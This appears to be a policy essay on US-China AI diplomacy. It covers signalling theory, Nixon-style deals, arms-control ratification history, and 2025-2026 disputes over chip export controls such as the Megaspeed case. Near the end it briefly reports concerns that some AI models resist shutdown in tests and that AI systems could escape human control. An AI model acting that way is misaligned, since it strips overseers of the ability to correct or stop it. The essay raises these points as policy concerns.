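It is only partly clear who pushed each step. Rhodium Group, a research firm, found that the Trump administration lacked a coordinated technology policy and that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had drafted the affiliates rule along with other measures meant to contain China. No public account appears to name the official who approved the rule's release. It was not Heid, whose nomination Trump had withdrawn earlier in September. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, called Heid a China hawk and said the withdrawal raised the question of whether Trump was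 softening. Anyone in Beijing who concluded that he was would have been surprised when the rule came out within weeks.

Even less is known about the Chinese side. Officials probably could not have designed such elaborate controls in ten days, so the American rule may have determined the timing of China's controls more than their content.

Beijing publicly treated the rule as deliberate American policy. On 12 October the Chinese commerce ministry, MOFCOM, described its own controls as normal regulation and said the affiliates rule was one of several American measures that had damaged the talks since Madrid. A ministry spokeswoman, He Yongqian, counted 20 such measures in just over 20 days, despite "repeated dissuasion". The newsletter Sinocism pointed out that she did not accuse Washington of breaking an agreement.

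Outside the ministry, opinions varied. Geopolitechs asked whether American agencies were working at cross-purposes. Pekingnology's *Beijing calls for talks with Washington* suggested that technocrats may have misled Trump. Brookings' *What awaits the next Trump-Xi meeting?* (2025), an essay on Beijing's perspective, described both sides' measures as bargaining chips. The idea of a split in Washington was therefore circulating in China, but Beijing still opposed the rule.

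The Americans were also unsure what had happened. Trump called the Chinese controls "a real surprise", and Greer said Beijing had given no warning. MOFCOM insisted it had given notice through an existing channel for export-control talks. Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"* asked whether someone in Washington had received the notice and not told Greer. The new AI incident channel could fail in the same way if an alert reached one agency and was not passed on.

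The sequence supports the idea that hawks strengthen each other, but it does not show that anyone intended a provocation. The Daily Signal's *Commerce's 50% Rule Is a National Security Victory* gave a practical reason for the rule. The Commerce Department listed the Chinese server company Inspur in 2023, but Inspur's subsidiaries kept acquiring American technology for government and military supercomputers until the department listed them too in March 2025. Officials could have set off the same events even if they only wanted to close that gap.

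American hawks can also argue that Beijing was going to restrict rare earths anyway. ISW (2025), a Washington research institute, took China's reluctance to relax its controls more broadly as a sign that it intended to limit American access permanently. If so, the affiliates rule gave Beijing an excuse, and holding the rule back would have done little more than delay the restrictions. But Beijing suspended the October controls once Washington offered something in return, so at least that part of its policy was negotiable.

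Hostile acts before a summit do not always derail it. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that China hawks in the administration had worked to undercut the case for better relations in the weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Washington imposed sanctions on Chinese satellite companies and oil refineries, and the White House accused Chinese entities of stealing AI technology in a memo. Beijing told its companies not to comply with the sanctions, but both presidents wanted the meeting, and it produced the promise of an AI dialogue.

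### Helping the other side's doves

If hostility strengthens the rival's hawks, restraint might have the opposite effect and help its doves. In the model, a leader somewhere between hawk and dove acts peacefully once he thinks his rival is likely enough to do the same. A government that could take a measure against its rival but doesn't gives the rival's doves some evidence to use in debates at home.

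Beijing may now be trying to work with the friendlier members of Trump's team. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Chinese officials attribute the latest American restrictions on chips in overseas data centres to divisions within the administration. She told Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, that Beijing should negotiate with the "friendly pockets" of Trump's team and not reimpose its controls on rare earths. This is an outside reading of Chinese strategy, but Xi's unusually warm welcome for Trump in Shenzhen fits it.

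Outsiders often misjudge who the doves are. In June 2025 the South China Morning Post described Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, as widely seen as one of the administration's biggest hawks on China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Trump was suggesting Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on a suspected chip smuggler to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Bessent, Beijing's main partner in the talks, complained that the Commerce Department had acted too late. A Chinese official who tried to help Bessent against Lutnick might therefore have helped the more hawkish of the two. Showing restraint toward the whole government is safer, because anyone who wants to keep the truce can then use it.

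Restraint can also embarrass the people it is meant to help. Trump got something in return for suspending the affiliates rule, but lawmakers still called the suspension a "giveaway" of national security tools in a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2025). An American dove who received an unrequested favour from Beijing would be even easier to attack. A quiet favour would avoid that problem but leave the dove with nothing to show sceptics. Foreign hawks may also see restraint as retreat. When the Commerce Department softened its guidance on Huawei's chips in May 2025, some people in China concluded that Washington was backing off, according to Geopolitechs' *Why the U.S. Accused China of Breaking the Geneva Deal*.

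Finally, a government can stage a split between its hawks and doves to win concessions. On 22 October 2025, shortly before the Busan meeting, American officials appeared to have leaked a renewed threat of software controls, and hours later Trump predicted a deal on "everything". Bishop (2025), who writes Sinocism, said the leak made Washington appear to be threatening escalation to get concessions. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) noted that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings. If Beijing rewarded him every time he then took a friendlier line, he would have good reason to keep hawkish officials in his government.

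The dispute over the affiliates rule was probably not staged, since officials had been arguing about the rule's timing for months. But Trump still traded the rule away in Busan, so a president can benefit from a split he did not plan. Beijing cannot easily tell a real split from a staged one, and Washington would have at least as much trouble judging a disagreement between Chinese ministries.

One way around this is to make restraint depend on what the other government does, whoever is behind it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that the two countries already had a tacit understanding of this kind, under which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as Chinese minerals kept flowing. Such a bargain gives doves in each capital a specific loss to point to when their own hawks want to break it. But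 nobody had published its terms. When American officials complained that magnets were arriving too slowly, and Beijing said that the November chip restrictions went against what the two sides had agreed, doves in both capitals had no text that could settle who was right.

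## Why hawkish leaders can sell an agreement more easily

Hawks have made some of the best-known agreements between rivals. Richard Nixon, who had built his career on anti-communism, visited Beijing in February 1972 and signed the first limits on nuclear missiles with Moscow three months later. Menachem Begin, a hardline Israeli prime minister, made peace with Egypt in 1979. Political scientists call this "Nixon to China," the idea that a leader known for distrusting a rival can win approval at home for a deal that would ruin a dove politically.

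### What voters learn from a signature

Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, explained the pattern as a problem of information. A government has specialists and intelligence reports, so it knows more than voters do about whether a rival is likely to keep an agreement. But voters are unsure of its motives and cannot simply take its word, because a government that wanted a deal for its own reasons would offer the same reassurances. Their support therefore also depends on who is proposing the deal, a combination Cukierman and Tommasi call the "policymaker-policy pair". An agreement is more convincing from a hawk, who probably had a good reason to sign it, than from a dove, who might have signed it anyway.

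In a hypothetical case, voters start out thinking there is an even chance that China would keep an agreement on AI, and they will support one only if they are at least 75% sure it would. They also know how often hawkish and dovish presidents would sign one.

| President | Signs if China would comply | Signs if China would cheat | Voters' confidence after the signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 100% | 100% | 50% |
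| Moderate | 100% | 20% | 83% |
| Hawk | 40% | 2% | 95% |

The dovish leader signs whether China would comply or cheat, so voters learn nothing from his signature and reject the deal even when it is safe. The hawkish leader is 20 times as likely to sign when China would comply as when it would cheat, so his signature makes voters almost certain that China will comply.

However, the hawk also turns down 60% of the safe deals. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz pointed out in 2005 that the leader best placed to make peace may want it least, so moderates may be the ones who deliver it. The moderate in the table gets every safe deal approved, but he signs a fifth of the unsafe ones. A voter who fears Chinese cheating much more than a missed agreement would still prefer the hawk.

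Elections can make hawks keener on diplomacy and doves less so. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, cites Schultz's point that a hawk who negotiates moves towards the political centre, where he may gain votes. A dove may take a tougher line than he would like, to avoid looking soft. But the prospect of an election can also lead a hawk to demand too much. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which hawks have more leverage to renegotiate a deal after an election, because they can credibly threaten to walk away. This can lead them to reject deals that would benefit both countries and, in extreme cases, to accept worse terms than a dove would have got.

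A hawkish leader's support for an agreement also helps only with people whose doubts are about facts. Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish issues that depend on information, on which everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values. A senator who doubts that inspectors could find a hidden data centre may change her mind when a hawkish president says they could, but his word won't sway her if she thinks the United States should never accept limits on its own technology.

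### The survey experiments

Historical cases are weak evidence on whether hawks can sell an agreement more easily. Doves who expect opposition at home may approach a rival only when they are confident it will respond well, which would inflate their success rate. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning whether the leader is described as a hawk or a dove.

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) ran a series of experiments and found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to start a reconciliation. This is probably because, when a hawk makes a peaceful gesture, voters infer that the policy is sound and that the hawk is more moderate than they had thought.

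In April and May 2021 the two researchers tested how people react when a rival country's leader makes a conciliatory gesture. They asked 4,575 American adults to imagine that in 2027 Russia closes some of its military bases in the Arctic. Half read that the Russian leader was known for favouring military solutions, and the other half that he was known for favouring diplomatic ones. The respondents then said whether the United States should close some of its own bases in return.

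In one version of the scenario, given to 2,186 respondents, the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic. When a hawkish Russian leader closed one of his seven bases, about 30% of respondents wanted to reciprocate. Support for reciprocating was 16 percentage points higher when the leader was a dove, and respondents were 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. When the leader closed five bases, the dove's advantage in support for reciprocating was 12 points, which was not significantly smaller than the 16 points for one base.

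The other 2,389 respondents read that Russia was the stronger power, with nine bases to the Americans' seven. When Russia closed one base and remained the stronger side, it made little difference whether its leader was a hawk or a dove. Only about 17% wanted to reciprocate when the leader was a hawk, and the share was less than three points higher for a dove, a difference that could be due to chance. A dove had a clear advantage, of six points, only when Russia closed seven of its nine bases and so became the weaker side.

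A hawkish reputation therefore seems to help a leader at home and hurt him abroad. But these respondents were judging invented leaders they knew only from a few lines of text, and no opposition party was telling them the deal was a trap. Every respondent also read a description of the Russian gesture, whereas most real voters barely follow arms control. Just before the Senate voted on the New START nuclear treaty in December 2010, 83% of Americans told the Pew Research Center they had heard little or nothing about it.

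The experiments also provide little evidence about Chinese opinion, because all the respondents lived in the United States. The researchers found that respondents who resembled political elites in age, education, income and similar traits mostly answered like the others. But this comparison doesn't account for a senator's access to classified briefings or ability to trade a vote for something she wants.

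### Why doves pay more for votes

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) use a formal model and four case studies to argue that a dove can also get an arms treaty approved, but has to concede more to do so. They call this extra concession the ratification premium. If Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, they write, "he could have gone to China, but his ticket would have been more expensive".

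In the model, the president and a few specialist senators know whether the rival can be trusted with a given deal, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. She is wary of a dovish president because he would like to cut weapons even if the rival kept its own. A specialist who is more hawkish than she is can reassure her by endorsing the treaty. In return, the specialist can demand concessions from the president, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover.

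Colleagues can rely on a hawkish specialist's endorsement of a treaty even though they know the president made concessions to get it. For example, the specialist might think that the treaty would reduce the country's security by the equivalent of $10 billion if the rival complied and $50 billion if it cheated. If he endorses the treaty in return for $15 billion of new weapons, colleagues who know about that exchange can tell that he expects the rival to comply.

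The five agreements below fit the pattern fairly well.

| Agreement | President | Senate vote | What the president offered hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Kennedy, Democrat | 80–19 | Four safeguards, including more underground tests |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 | New submarines and bombers; equal limits in the next treaty |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | None held | Defence budget growth of about 4% |
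| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | 95–0 | Very little |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 | About $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation |

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Joint Chiefs of Staff would support it only with four safeguards, and President Kennedy promised the Senate he would provide them. The United States would keep testing underground, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere and improve its ability to detect Soviet tests. Kreps and colleagues also credit the endorsement of Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator from Washington state, with helping the treaty win Senate approval.

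Nixon's SALT I agreement froze the building of new long-range missiles for five years and left the Soviet Union with more of them. Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said that the administration had been "determined to do" this anyway. To satisfy Senator Henry Jackson, a determined critic, Nixon backed an amendment calling for any later treaty to give both sides equal limits. Jackson accepted this promise of a better deal next time. Nixon gave up little by backing the amendment, because the presidents who negotiated SALT II had to meet its terms.

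Carter had a harder time with SALT II. Jackson compared it to appeasement, so the White House turned to Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia whom colleagues trusted on defence. "SALT is incredibly complicated. It hurts your head," explained Lawton Chiles, a senator from Florida. Carter had requested that the defence budget grow by 3% a year after inflation, and Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4 to 5%. Carter resisted for months, then announced about 4% on 12 December 1979. Two weeks later, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the treaty's chances of ratification.

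New START offers the cleanest comparison, because it resembled the treaty that Bush had signed with Moscow eight years earlier. The Senate had approved Bush's treaty unanimously, although John Kerry complained that it was flimsy and hard to verify. Obama promised $80 billion for nuclear modernisation when he submitted New START in May 2010, and added $4.1 billion in November. His officials contacted Jon Kyl, the leading Republican sceptic, at least 30 times, but Kyl still opposed the treaty, though another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed it. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, recalled that senators did not trust the president to have made "the best, smartest deal he could".

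But other things had changed between the two treaties. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, Republicans and Democrats had grown further apart, and New START contained a new inspection system for senators to criticise. Kreps and colleagues concede that a Republican who thinks a treaty is dangerous and one who wants to deny a Democrat a victory will usually behave the same way. So Obama may have faced opposition partly because he was a dove and partly because he was a Democrat.

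The idea that dovish leaders must concede more than hawkish ones to win support for an agreement is also hard to test, because Nixon made large promises too. They count as small concessions only because he wanted to keep them, and the main evidence for that is Kissinger's memoir. Nixon had also requested extra money for Trident before he signed SALT I, which is some further evidence.

### How the payments undo restraint

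A president who wins votes for a treaty by promising weapons programs undoes part of what the treaty achieved. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the 1963 test ban than before it, though the later tests were all underground. The ban reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not stop the United States or the Soviet Union from developing new warheads. New START lowered the limit on deployed warheads to 1,550, but the money Obama promised helped modernize the weapons that remained. A dove may even end up spending more on the military than a more moderate president would have chosen to.

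Some concessions made to win support for an agreement weaken it less than others. Kennedy's promise to improve the detection of Soviet tests strengthened the test ban because it made cheating harder to hide. His promise of more underground tests undid much of the restraint the ban was meant to bring.

This account almost leaves out the foreign government, which in the model can't back out when it sees what the president has promised the hawks. That simplification was reasonable for Moscow, which does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered the hawks. It fits Beijing much less well, as the dispute over the affiliates rule showed.

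### What Trump could sell, and at what price

Trump has the right reputation for a Nixon-style deal. In *Foreign Policy Hawks and Doves poll results*, a survey taken during Joe Biden's presidency, 55% of Americans called Trump a foreign policy hawk and 13% called him a dove. The figures for Nixon were 38% and 15%. Trump has also spoken out against international regulation of AI, so if he signed a limit, voters could infer that he had seen something alarming.

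But senators would draw that conclusion only if they thought Trump was reluctant to sign. He has praised Xi warmly and wants China to buy US farm goods and energy. If senators suspect that he would accept almost any AI agreement as part of a good trade deal, they will learn as little from his signature as from the dove's in the first table. The lawmakers who called his suspension of the affiliates rule a "giveaway" evidently did not assume that he had good reasons for it just because he is a hawk.

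Before Trump's 2018 talks with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, political scientists disagreed about whether his hawkish reputation would help him at home. Mattes and Weeks raised the possibility in Good Authority, a political science publication. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz replied in *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace* that American politics had become more complicated since Nixon's day. The talks collapsed in 2019 without a deal to put before Congress, so the argument was never settled.

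Trump could probably start a dialogue or an alert channel without making concessions to win support at home. But if he needed a law to open American data centres to Chinese inspectors, hawks in Congress could demand something in return, most obviously tighter export controls on chips or more money for military AI. Either could undermine the deal more than nuclear modernisation undermined New START.

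New chip controls would hurt China directly and break the reported understanding on technology restrictions and minerals. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published the day after the Shenzhen meeting, listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente. If Trump offered senators further controls in exchange for their votes, he might lose Beijing's consent before the Senate voted. A promise to keep the existing controls would be a safer offer, although hawks would want something in return for giving up the chance to tighten them.

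Offering hawks money for military AI could undermine the agreement. A missile treaty leaves plenty of military spending outside its scope, but AI is harder to divide up, so a new military programme could easily produce the capabilities the agreement was supposed to limit. Chinese planners would have good reason to see the programme as a way around it. Trump would do better to offer hawks money for monitoring Chinese compliance or defending American networks. Even defensive research can alarm a rival, but monitoring would at least help the agreement work, as better detection of nuclear tests helped the 1963 test ban.

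### Whether Beijing needs a hawk too

The argument for hawks depends on voters, and Xi does not face any. Goldfien argues that a dove is better placed than a hawk to make peace in an autocracy, because the dove wants an agreement more and does not need to persuade a suspicious public. Some autocrats answer to senior officials, but those officials usually know a great deal about foreign affairs, so they have less need to judge a deal by who proposes it. On this view, a hawkish reputation would gain Xi little at home, and the most promising pairing is a hawk in the democracy and a dove in the autocracy.

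Goldfien supports this with two cases, Reagan's negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev and Begin's with the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat. In both, the autocrat took bold steps that a more accountable leader might not have risked, and he valued a hawkish partner who could get his own country to accept the agreement. This partly answers the worry from the Arctic experiments, because Xi may doubt Trump's sincerity and still prefer him to a friendlier president who could not win the votes for an agreement.

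But both cases ended in peace and involved the same pairing, so they cannot show that other pairings do worse. Nixon's visit to China, which gave the theory its name, also fits Goldfien's version poorly, because Mao Zedong was not a dove. His troops had fought the Americans in Korea. Nixon and Mao had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, which may have mattered more than either man's reputation. A shared fear of an AI accident could similarly bring Trump and Xi together, if both came to feel it strongly enough.

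### Deals that rest on one leader

An agreement that depends on a hawk's reputation may not last after he leaves office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. A dovish successor would have to defend the agreement without Trump's credibility, and a hawkish one could call it Trump's personal favour to Xi. Beijing therefore has reason to trust any US promise less and to take its own benefits early.

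The nuclear record is more encouraging than this suggests. The Senate approved Nixon's 1972 treaty on missile defences by 88 votes to 2, and Reagan's 1987 missile treaty by 93 to 5. Republican presidents eventually withdrew from both, so large majorities and hawkish signatories did not protect the treaties permanently. But each treaty lasted about three decades and survived several changes of party in the White House.

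The Senate approved those agreements, but it has not approved Trump's understandings with Xi. A president who avoids a Senate vote doesn't have to make concessions to win it, and Kreps and colleagues expect growing polarisation to make avoiding one more tempting, especially for Democrats. But he then lacks the support of senators like Corker or Nunn, who would have publicly vouched for the deal and would look foolish if the next president dropped it without cause. If Trump wants an AI agreement to outlast his presidency, he may have to make concessions to hawks in Congress for support he doesn't need while he is in office.

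## Factions in Washington

Scott Bessent was a dove on talks with China and a hawk on chips in the same week of November 2026. He leads the American side of the AI dialogue, but he complained on television that the Commerce Department had been too slow to stop American chips reaching Chinese companies, while his own department was writing stricter controls. Other people in Washington combine the two issues differently, so it helps to consider separately whether each person favors denying China advanced chips and whether they favor seeking agreed limits on AI with China.

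### Two questions, four positions

| | Seek agreed limits | Refuse limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Deny China chips** | Bessent, cautiously; advocates of talks under pressure; advocates of a joint slowdown | Opponents of any AI arms control; probably some China hawks in Congress |
| **Sell China more chips** | Hardly anyone in Washington | Chip sellers, and investors who oppose regulation |

People who would deny China chips and reject arms control want the United States to win the AI race and think a treaty would get in the way. Dodge and Hochberg call for controls on hardware, cloud access, software and the movement of skilled people in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Republican senators Tom Cotton, Pete Ricketts and Jim Banks sound similar on chips. They pressed for action against a suspected smuggler, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted*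 (2026). But they were talking only about chips, and a senator can want tighter controls without opposing every agreement.

Others would deny China chips partly to get an agreement. Chris McGuire, who ran AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, thinks Beijing will accept limits only once it is far behind. AI policy researcher Hausenloy (2025) described a more radical version, in which the United States would hold back its own most powerful systems in return for Chinese restraint it could verify. Supporters of a joint slowdown like this think the race may be dangerous whoever wins it.

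Hausenloy counted the chipmaker Nvidia, Meta and the investor Marc Andreessen among the "accelerationists", who resist regulation at home and warn that it would help China. Nvidia has lobbied against export controls, although such warnings can make accelerationists sound like China hawks. AI laboratories have less reason than Nvidia to want chips sold to their Chinese rivals, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has publicly backed the controls.

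The remaining position, that China should get more chips and both countries should agree to limits on AI, is close to what Beijing wants. Brundage and Werner come nearest to it in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025). They think export controls only delay powerful Chinese AI, but they do not propose lifting them.

Government departments are harder to place in a faction. Bessent was describing confidence-building measures when he said on 10 November that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen, he announced a promise of human involvement in military actions. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, would have to carry out that promise, so its consent would matter more than the Treasury's. Marco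 Rubio is both secretary of state and national security adviser, so the positions of the State Department and the National Security Council are not independent of each other.

### The Megaspeed dispute

The United States bans the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips in another country. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, served Chinese customers this way from data centres in Southeast Asia. It bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips, according to an Associated Press report carried by WOKV. Investigators suspect that it also sent chips on to China, which would break American export rules. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

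The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company alongside Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal case. This timeline comes from a joint statement by the two departments, which The Korea Times summarised in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

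The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List of restricted companies. McGuire asked whether Nvidia's ban had covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries and said the company kept buying chips after the ban, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

The case became a scandal in early November, when the New York Times reported that US intelligence suspected Alice Huang of spying for China and that she had had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Beijing called the spying claim "groundless", and the US attorney general said the Justice Department had not confirmed it. On 13 November Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but "Commerce has the pen", a remark clearly aimed at Howard Lutnick,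 the commerce secretary.

Bessent made that claim on the record, and Ricketts repeated most of it in a post quoted in Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a committee from the Commerce, State, Defence and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It normally adds companies by majority vote, so it is unclear why the other departments did not outvote Commerce if they were as united as Bessent said.

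Much of the reporting on these internal disputes relies on unnamed officials. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* summarises an Axios report that Bessent challenged Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room on 5 November. A Commerce spokesperson said that "no such conversation" took place. Axios' sources also claimed that Lutnick had resisted listing the company since autumn 2025 because he feared a trade fight with Beijing. One said Lutnick received a warning memo from Rubio in May.

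The Washington Post reported that Trump had told Lutnick three times to pursue tighter chip controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. Trump's public remarks on 16 November are hard to reconcile with that report. Hindustan Times quoted him telling reporters that one of the two aides wanted good relations with Beijing and the other wanted a "blow-up", and that he understood both sides. He said Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing to avoid a blow-up, and ruled out replacing him. Trump would have had little reason to be so relaxed if Lutnick had ignored his orders three times. Either the orders were less firm than the Washington Post's sources suggested, or Trump had come round to Lutnick's view.

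Lutnick has a better defence than his critics acknowledge. His department added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and late November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and Washington also held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. A freeze that broad looks more like a government policy of keeping the trade truce, which Bessent had helped negotiate, than a favour to one company. The Washington Post reported that Lutnick also thought the United States gained from keeping China reliant on American AI technology.

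The administration had already loosened its rules on direct sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain advanced chips and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). By May it had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese companies, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in RadarOnline's *Howard Lutnick Agrees to Testify on Nvidia After Subpoena Threat* (2026). The committee said the Pentagon had linked some of the buyers to China's military.

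The Commerce Department finally listed Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November, four days after Trump met Xi. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert chips, but did not say that they had done so.

### The rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia and three days before he met Xi, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. The department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Katten's law firm summary, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Treasury's chief negotiator with China therefore also led a department that had helped write the new controls.

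Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 16,000 units each, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips. The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting an order between sites that share the work.

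The rule also covers chips already installed. Operators serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre's operator will not disclose its customers, the government presumes the supplier knew about the forbidden use. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of the final customer, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and files monthly reports. Chinese shopping and social media companies can still rent chips for systems that recommend products and posts.

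The rule took effect on publication, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* dates to 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", but Xi still met Trump.

The affair complicates the advice that Beijing should work with the "friendly pockets" of Trump's team. Bessent is the obvious partner because he runs the trade and AI talks, but the Treasury, which he heads, wrote the rule. In 2025 Chinese officials could suspect that the Commerce Department had issued the affiliates rule without the negotiators' support, but they had much less reason to suspect that of the Treasury's rule.

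Bessent's two roles could still help the talks, because colleagues are less likely to undermine a negotiator who controls both the concessions and the pressure. The rule is also easy to revise. Companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and the trade truce expires nine days before that. Hawks in Congress will probably worry that Trump means to trade the rule away, as he did with the affiliates rule in Busan.

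### The case against signing anything

Dodge and Hochberg oppose AI arms control. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They also think limits would slow the United States, which is ahead, and give China time to catch up. They doubt that inspectors could check compliance, because the same model serves peaceful and hostile uses.

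Denying chips to China avoids all three problems, because the United States and its allies can do it without its consent. They make most of the best chips and chipmaking tools, and Dodge and Hochberg estimate that good policy could preserve this advantage for up to ten years.

The point about catching up is strong against a cap on how capable models may be, because China could keep advancing until it reached the cap. It has much less force against a rule that both countries must test new models for their ability to help make biological weapons, which would leave the American lead roughly where it was. Dodge and Hochberg also worry that some models resist being shut down in tests. Keeping chips from China would do nothing to make an American model easier to shut down. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section containing that example.)

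The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more open to diplomacy. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* supports regular talks and crisis channels but opposes binding commitments because of what happened with two twentieth-century treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, but Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely after the other signatories had designed their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention while secretly building a huge weapons programme. R Street fears both outcomes with AI because the two sides would have nothing like battleship tonnage to measure.

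These cases show that a rival can exploit a treaty, but they do not clearly show that the United States would have done better without one. The naval treaty had held Japan to a smaller fleet than America's, and Washington had not built all the ships it was allowed. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. A better lesson would be that the United States should not sign away anything it would badly miss if the other side cheated.

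R Street also objects to Bessent's role. It thinks the Treasury should not set technical standards for AI safety, and it fears that finance officials will agree to binding commitments because they need results from a summit. The 2026 summits have produced no known binding commitments.

### The case for talks under pressure

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, agrees that Beijing will not accept serious limits now, but thinks Washington can change Beijing's mind. Both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, so they have something to negotiate about. But he estimates that China is only about eight months behind the United States, and says its leaders therefore care more about closing the gap than about safety. He also says they use safety talks to seek relief from export controls, as the Chinese delegation did in Geneva in 2024.

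McGuire's plan is to talk with China only about safety while closing every loophole in the chip controls. He expects Chinese firms to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so he thinks tighter controls could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a serious threat and might accept limits on their own models in exchange for modest limits on American ones. He expects them to comply because better American AI would make cheating easier to detect and punish.

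The plan would coherently explain Bessent's actions in November, though he has not publicly endorsed it. Its weak point may be in Washington, because a longer American lead would probably narrow the range of deals that could win approval there. Hawks might see no reason to accept even modest limits, just as China became willing to discuss them. Beijing could also respond to the pressure by restricting rare earth exports again, as it did in 2025.

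McGuire uses nuclear history mainly to show that fear can push rivals to agree. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons at the time, which supports his argument. But the two countries did not agree to limit missile numbers until 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

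### The case for wider cooperation

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and Grace Werner doubt that pressure can delay China for long enough. Chinese engineers are highly skilled, and DeepSeek produced a strong model in early 2025 with relatively few chips. Each added chip also improves performance less than the last, so a large lead in computing power produces a smaller lead in performance. Brundage and Werner conclude that the United States will eventually have to live with powerful Chinese AI and should start working with Beijing on shared dangers, such as engineered pathogens and AI systems that escape human control.

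Brundage and Werner envisage the United States and China continuing to compete while making agreements on AI, as Washington and Moscow did when they signed arms agreements during the Cold War. They worry most that Chinese leaders might come to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule and respond by cutting corners on safety, bringing forward plans to invade Taiwan or putting the country's AI companies under a single national champion. They therefore want Washington to reassure Beijing that it is not trying to destabilise the party's rule. They also suggest that the US government pay to fix security flaws in open-source software, which would protect users everywhere, including in China.

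They hoped that Trump would find this easier than his predecessors because he makes deals on shared interests and cares less about spreading liberal values. The summits of 2026 partly support this, although the two governments have agreed on very little so far.

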